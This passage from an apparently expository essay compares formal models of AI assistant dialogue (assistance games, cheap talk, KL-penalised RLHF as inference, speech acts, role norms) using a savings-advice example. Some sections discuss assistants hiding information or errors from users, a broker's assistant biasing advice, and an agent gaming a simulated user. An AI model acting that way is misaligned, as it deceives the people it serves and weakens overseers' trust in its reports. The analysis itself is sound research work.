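Developers can't rely on users' ratings to enforce these rules. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Developers therefore need a separate check on accuracy, but it wouldn't catch an assistant that picks only the true facts that favour buying, as in the two remarks about index funds that misled reader B.

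Consent also separates the tutor from the conspiracy theorist, since the student asked to change and D asked not to. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward functions score actions and their results in the world, so they can represent a wish about one's own future preferences only indirectly. They suggest letting the reward functions score changes in θ as well. The student could then put a positive value on coming to enjoy statistics, and D could put a negative value on becoming keen on shares. But people also change their minds about what they agreed to. If a patient who asked for help to stop gambling tells the therapist halfway through to drop the subject, the designer still has to decide whether the request or the objection counts.

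## Other ways to formalise dialogue

In an MDP where the therapist is the agent, a patient who tells the therapist to drop the subject is part of the environment, like the air around a thermostat. Other formalisms treat the patient as a second decision-maker, allow the two speakers to have different goals, replace reward maximisation with a rule for updating probabilities, or start from the duties of a role.

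### The user as a second player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game that later papers call an assistance game. It keeps the states, transitions and discount factor of an MDP and changes the rest:

- The human and the machine each have their own actions.
- Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ.
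- Only the human observes θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value.

In the savings conversation, θ records when the user needs the money and what they owe, and the user's messages are moves in the game. The POMDP treated the chance that reader B discloses the debt as a fixed number. In the game, B chooses whether to disclose it, and has good reason to because B shares the assistant's reward. In the POMDP example, fitting advice is worth 1, a "yes" to a debtor is worth −6, asking a question subtracts 0.2 and one user in five is a debtor. With these values, under the best pair of policies, debtors mention the debt in their first message and the assistant says "yes" to everyone else. The average reward is then 1, while asking averages 0.8 even if every debtor answers honestly.

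The pair works only if debtors know that the assistant will take silence to mean "no debts". With users who don't know this, the same assistant says "yes" to everyone and averages −0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and note that a real system has to cope with imperfect coordination. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how players could learn to coordinate by playing many times. In its approach, the human seldom changes policy and the assistant adapts quickly, but this takes repeated play, and someone deciding where to put their life savings may play only once.

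Sharing a reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that inferred a clear preference from this would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04 but show the robot that their preference is weak, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. A user who describes their finances before asking about a fund likewise does some extra work to get better advice.

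Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. The game adds an account of where that policy comes from. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the machine's beliefs depend on the human's entire policy, not just on the action it observes. For example, "Not soon" is good evidence against a debt only if debtors would have said something else.

### Learning while helping

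*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance games with systems that first learn a reward function and then act on it. In its example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at work, without knowing which filling she wants. Every filling needs the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, ask Alice when she gets home, and then add the filling. A system that finishes learning before it starts acting can't carry out this plan. It also can't tell which questions will matter, because that depends on what it will do. In the savings conversation, an assistant could explain fund fees straight away, since that helps both readers, and ask about debts when the user is ready to buy.

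Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in Minecraft with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees the plan of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the human's actions. Each correct change earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

PPO learned to do almost nothing in this game, because the human's actions made the shared reward noisy and the clearest early signal was that placing blocks tends to lose points. In AssistanceZero, a network predicts the house and the human's next move, and a tree search uses those predictions during training to find good actions for the assistant. With a simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's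 helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

They also had to find a good model of the human. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Simulated humans that only imitated people were too slow, at 8–10%. Those that combined imitation with planning completed 25–26%, about the same as real people.

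Laidlaw and colleagues offer an untested sketch for language models. Messages are the actions, written task descriptions serve as θ, one model plays the user, and another uses the description to judge whether the assistant completed the task. If the description included reader B's debt, the judge would mark down a plain "yes" even if the simulated B was happy with it. But if the simulated user's behaviour is fixed, the user is again part of the environment, and the problem is a POMDP of the kind Dai and colleagues used for vague shopping requests.

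### Asking, acting and correcting

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply assistance games to language models without further training. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model guess several things the user might want and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then compares two values:

- **Asking:** the expected value of acting after the user's answer, minus the cost of the question and answer.
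- **Acting:** the expected reward of acting now, plus the expected value of acting again after a correction, minus the cost of correcting.

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences on a household planning task. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. General reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

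Corrections can change the best reply to the savings message. Suppose the assistant says "yes" at once, and a debtor who objects loses 0.3 for the trouble but then gets good advice. If every debtor objects before buying, saying "yes" at once is worth 0.94, compared with 0.8 for asking. The advantage disappears if more than about one debtor in ten buys without objecting.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) adds the option of covering several interpretations in one answer. "Yes if you won't need the money for five years, no if you owe it soon" serves both readers, and reader B doesn't have to reveal the debt. But the user has to read more and recognise which case applies.

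All these methods depend on how well the system models the user. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user revealed another detail each time. The researchers switched to a stricter simulator for training. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) shows that an assistant can do more harm than good if it assumes that people know what they like when they are still finding out. This could happen with reader C, who had no plans for the money until the assistant mentioned a home.

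*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to harmful actions. It proposes that the assistant increase the person's influence over what happens next (their "empowerment") instead of inferring what they want. This approach might protect reader B by keeping the money within reach, but it could steer reader A away from a suitable investment.

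### Helpful reasons to hide information

In the basic assistance game, both players can see everything except θ, which is hidden from the machine. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends the game so that each player sees only part of the world.

In one example, an assistant installs software that works half the time, with error logging off by default. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the user's best choice is not to run it, which earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user can check the log and run the experiment only if the installation worked, which earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals errors. In a similar example from Lang and colleagues, RLHF gave the assistant an incentive to hide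 errors, because its reward depended on what the rater saw.

But Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for an assistant to hide information from a user whose goal it shares:

- **To pass on what it knows.** An assistant that knows which versions of a program are compatible, but can't say so, can remove the others from the list the user sees.
- **To learn what the user wants.** A user choosing between two similar computers reveals little. If the assistant makes one look like a different type, the choice reveals which type the user prefers.
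- **To prevent mistakes.** People may choose better with less information.

If both players can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't need to hide anything for the first two reasons. Conversation seems to allow this, although Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time and that people and machines may misunderstand each other.

Mistakes are still possible even if neither player knows anything the other doesn't. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a user chooses between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better option. The user's chance of choosing correctly is a logistic function of the difference in expected value between the options. With the summary, the user compares an expected value of 4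 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user is almost always right when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, which lowers the average to 3.86.

An assistant could use the same argument to justify leaving a fund's fees out of its answer. The transcript wouldn't show whether it was helping the user choose or helping a broker sell. The theory also assumes that the assistant has the right model of the user's mistakes, and an assistant that underestimates the user will hide too much.

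### Speakers who want different things

A fraudster who asks about investment scams doesn't share a goal with a well-designed assistant, and a customer doesn't fully share one with a broker's chatbot. The people an assistant serves may also disagree with each other. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Each has a reason to exaggerate. When a couple asks about joint savings, for example, one partner might overstate a dislike of risk. In the paper's game, people show their preferences by making choices of their own, so anyone who misleads the robot has to make choices that are worse for them.

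A message in a chat may cost nothing. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case, now known as cheap talk. A sender knows a fact t and sends a free message that the receiver can't check. The receiver then picks an action a that affects both. In the standard example, t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the payoffs are:

receiver: −(a − t)²    sender: −(a − t − b)²

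The receiver wants the action to match the fact, while the sender wants it to be higher by b. Suppose the fact is t, the share of a user's savings that belongs in an index fund. A broker's assistant knows t but wants the user to invest 10 percentage points more, so b is 0.1. The user knows about this bias. Precise advice can't be credible, because if the user believed "invest 40%", the assistant would say it when the right share was 30%.

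In equilibrium, the assistant can convey at most two levels, "a little" when the right share is below 30% and "a lot" when it is above. The user responds by investing 15% or 65%, the midpoints of those ranges. At exactly 30%, the broker would like the user to invest 40%, which is equally far from both responses, so the assistant gains nothing by switching messages. The assistant can give finer advice when the bias is smaller, but when it is 0.25 or more, the user learns nothing from the messages.

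The model also explains why a stated purpose is weak evidence of intent. A fraudster and a worried daughter may both want the same detailed answer about scams. If some message gets that answer, both can send it, so the message doesn't help the assistant tell the two apart. This supports OpenAI's decision to judge what a reply makes possible instead of relying mainly on the user's apparent intent.

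Cheap talk is less useful for describing ordinary users, who may not know a chatbot's bias or adjust for it correctly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to imitate receivers who update their beliefs in various ways. One kind of receiver raises the likelihood ratio of the evidence to a power before applying Bayes' rule. If a user gives a fund a 50% chance of being suitable, then hears an argument that is four times as likely if the fund is suitable than if it isn't, Bayes' rule gives 80%. A receiver with a power of 0.5 arrives at 67%, and one with a power of 1.5 arrives at 89%. Simulating several such receivers could show whether an assistant's arguments mislead credulous users more than sceptical ones.

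### Conversations before a jury

Crawford and Sobel's model has one message and one action. In message exchange games, which Asher, Paul and Venant developed in a 2017 paper, two speakers take turns and the conversation may go on forever. *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (2018) defines such a game by the set of possible conversations and a jury. The jury specifies which conversations, finished or endless, count as a win for each player.

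For a broker's assistant, the jury could be a regulator that reads transcripts. The assistant might win if it never contradicts itself and eventually answers every question about fees. A single contradiction is enough to lose, but no finite part of an endless conversation can show whether the assistant will keep answering, because it can always promise to answer later. A discounted return can't express this condition exactly, since two conversations that match for the first thousand turns have almost the same return, even if the assistant wins only one of them. Real chats end, however, so a reward that depends on the whole history can represent the jury's verdict.

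The formalism is useful because it includes a judge, which an MDP leaves outside the model. It doesn't specify who the judge should be or give the judge access to private facts, such as a debt that reader B never mentions. *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) separates "verdict games", in which a judge decides from the dialogue alone, from conversations whose success depends on later events. Its example of the latter is therapy, which succeeds if the patient's life or mental health improves. Financial advice also fits this second category, because its success depends on whether the user can pay next month.

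*Different Games in Dialogue* (2023) objects that most conversations have no outside jury and don't continue indefinitely. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), which studies non-cooperative dialogue such as courtroom questioning, says the jury naturally suits trials but changes the original scoring function, partly for practical reasons. Developers who want to train an assistant would have to build a scoring function, and a reward model for transcripts is the obvious candidate.

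### Training as Bayesian inference

Maximising a reward favours a single best reply, even when several are good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this makes reinforcement learning the wrong description of how developers train language models. RLHF avoids the problem through its penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log ratio of probabilities. For a fixed prompt, training maximises:

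J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Both averages are over replies y from the model π. DPO starts from the known solution to this problem:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

To see why this is the solution, solve it for r(y), as DPO does, and put the result into the first formula. The terms with π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β · E[log(π(y) / π\*(y))]

The last average is the KL divergence between π and π\*. It is never negative and is zero only when they are equal, so π\* is the best policy.

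The target has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. Here is an example with three replies to the savings message:

| Reply | Reward | Starting model | Target with β = 1 | Target with β = 0.5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| General caution | 2 | 39% | 57% | 38% | 0% |
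| Clarifying question | 4 | 1% | 11% | 54% | 100% |

No ordinary reward in the bandit can make the fourth column the only optimal policy, because a mixture never scores higher than the best reply in it. It is less clear whether a developer should want a particular mixture. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that one might want only the best output for tasks such as translation, but add that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

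The Bayesian view also separates the choice of target from the method for reaching it. A developer can set the probability of forbidden replies to zero and keep the other replies in their original proportions. In this example, banning the direct answer gives 97.5% general caution and 2.5% questions. The developer can then approximate the target by training, or by generating replies and discarding the forbidden ones. If the assistant behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the method failed to reach it.

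Korbak and colleagues point to another training method that minimises a different divergence and gets comparable results, though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They take this as evidence that matching a distribution matters more than maximising reward. But their target distribution still depends on the reward, so the raters' mistakes carry over into it. They say their account offers little guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters.

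### When the user's replies come in between

The derivation assumes that the model controls the whole text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the derivation for whole trajectories, so that each trajectory's probability grows with exp(r/β). If the trajectory is a conversation, this target distribution makes good user messages more likely along with good assistant replies, but the assistant can't choose what the user writes or whether the user has a debt.

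Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows what goes wrong if an agent uses such a target anyway. With the scale β included, as in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), exact inference values a reply y after history h as:

Q(h, y) = r(h, y) + β log E[exp(V(h′) / β)]

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses r(h, y) + E[V(h′)] instead. The two agree if the next state h′ is certain, as it is when the model adds a token to its own reply. If h′ depends on chance, the exponential gives too much weight to the best outcomes.

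Return to the values from the POMDP example, with β = 1, and let half of the debtors disclose when asked:

| First reply | Value under exact inference | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct "yes" | 0.78 | −0.4 |
| Question, then "yes" to "not soon" | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| General caution | 0 | 0 |

Exact inference ranks the direct answer first, although that answer is the worst of the three on average. The calculation assumes that the conversation went well, which lowers the probability that the person who heard "yes" is a debtor from 20% to about 0.02%. Levine calls such values optimistic and warns that they lead to risk-seeking behaviour.

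The remedy is to hold the probabilities of the user's messages at their true values and adjust only the assistant's. This restores the ordinary average over next states, but the result is reinforcement learning in a turn-level MDP with a drift penalty, and the optimal policy no longer reproduces the full posterior. The Bayesian view is therefore exact for training on single replies, but conversation still requires planning for what the user might do.

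### What a speaker leaves unsaid

Inference can also describe how people understand one another. In the rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, a listener considers what a sensible speaker would have said in each possible situation. The model closely predicted how people interpreted one-word descriptions in simple games with shapes.

In a small example, the assistant asks whether the user needs the money this year. The user is equally likely to need part or all of it, and can answer "some" or "all". "Some" is literally true in both cases.

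1. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each case 50%. One who hears "all" is certain.
2. A speaker chooses words in proportion to how likely the literal listener is to get the right idea. Someone who needs everything says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. Someone who needs part always says "some".
3. A listener who reasons about this speaker applies Bayes' rule. After "some", the chance that the user needs only part of the money is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

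The same reasoning makes silence informative. If debtors usually mention their debts, a message that mentions none suggests that the writer has none. But reader B may not realise that debts matter, in which case the listener draws the wrong conclusion even though the calculation is sound. The model also requires a list of things the speaker could have said, which is hard to write for open-ended text, and it doesn't specify how to act on the interpretation. REVOIR avoids the list by having a language model rate how well each guess about the user's intent fits the conversation.

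In "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979), the philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game with a running score. The score includes what the speakers presuppose, which things they are talking about and how precise they need to be. Unlike a baseball player, a speaker can often change the score by acting as if it were different. If someone says something that requires a presupposition and nobody objects, the presupposition becomes part of the score. Lewis called this accommodation.

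The assistant might tell reader B, "Once the $20,000 is in the fund, you can reinvest the dividends." The sentence is accurate about dividends, but it presupposes that B will invest everything. If B doesn't object, the conversation continues as if they had agreed on that. A reward model that checks only explicit claims would miss this presupposition. In an MDP, Lewis's conversational score could serve as a compact summary of the history, like the output of Hutter's map φ. But Lewis gave no algorithm for computing the score and no objective for the speakers, so it would supply only the state.

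### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) bases alignment on the duties that come with a role. A human financial adviser, for example, would ask about debts because that is part of the job, without first calculating what the question is worth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject three common assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that AI should therefore follow the preferences of one or more people. They argue that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, whose axioms Bowling and colleagues use to derive a reward. The theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

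Instead, they propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. For a financial assistant, the standards might require it to ask about debts and timing before recommending an investment, and to disclose any commission. The duty to ask protects reader B even if only 1% of users have debts and answering directly would have the higher average value, though reader A has to send one extra message. A tutor would have different duties, including some duty to change what the student believes.

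Negotiating over every reply would be impossible, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests approximating the agreement that the affected parties would reach, using simpler methods when time or computing power is short. An assistant could follow a standard rule about debts in ordinary cases. If a user says that the money belongs to a sister, it could spend more effort working out what both of them would accept. The sister's interests would then count directly, whereas an assistance game with one human counts them only as far as the user cares about her. But the assistant would still be guessing at her views.

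Developers already train models on written principles, though without that kind of negotiation. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies according to a list of principles, then fine-tuned it on the results. A model then judged which of two replies better followed a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these judgements and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

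That method keeps the MDP. The judge uses the principles to score replies, and training proceeds as in RLHF. Many role norms would fit into an MDP in the same way. For example, "Ask about debts before recommending an investment" is a condition on the conversation history, so a reward or a cost can represent it.

Other norms don't fit into a reward function. A rule that people with the same finances must get the same answer requires comparing separate conversations, and a strict priority for honesty over helpfulness generally can't be expressed as a single reward. A ban on recommending a fund *because* it pays a commission concerns the assistant's reasons, and two assistants could write the same recommendation for different reasons. A developer could instead give the assistant these norms to consult while it writes, so that they guide its reasoning directly. Training it to do so reliably would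 probably still involve examples or rewards.

Written principles also need interpretation. "Act in the client's interest" doesn't settle whether the assistant should buy shares for user D, who has asked it to refuse such requests. A model that applies the principles may also fall back on its own habits, as Alloula and colleagues found when judges largely ignored changes to a safety policy. Until people negotiate the standards, the developer who writes the principles decides whose judgement counts.

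### The four families side by side

| Family | What is hidden | Who acts | Where harm enters | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | The user's goal and circumstances, and sometimes other facts about the world | The user and the assistant, who share a reward | As a loss of shared reward, so harm to others counts only if the user's reward includes it | REVOIR, on ambiguous questions and household planning with simulated users |
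| Cheap talk and message exchange games | What the sender knows, or each speaker's beliefs | Speakers with their own goals, sometimes before a jury | In the receiver's losses or the jury's winning conditions | Training models to imitate how people respond to persuasion |
| Inference | Which replies are good, or what a speaker means | A model that updates probabilities; in speech act models, a speaker and a listener | In the reward used as evidence; speech act models have no separate term for it | KL penalties are common in RLHF |
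| Role norms and written principles | How a norm applies to a particular user | The assistant, under standards that others set | As a breach of duty, which may have no price | Developers train on written principles; negotiated standards are still a proposal |
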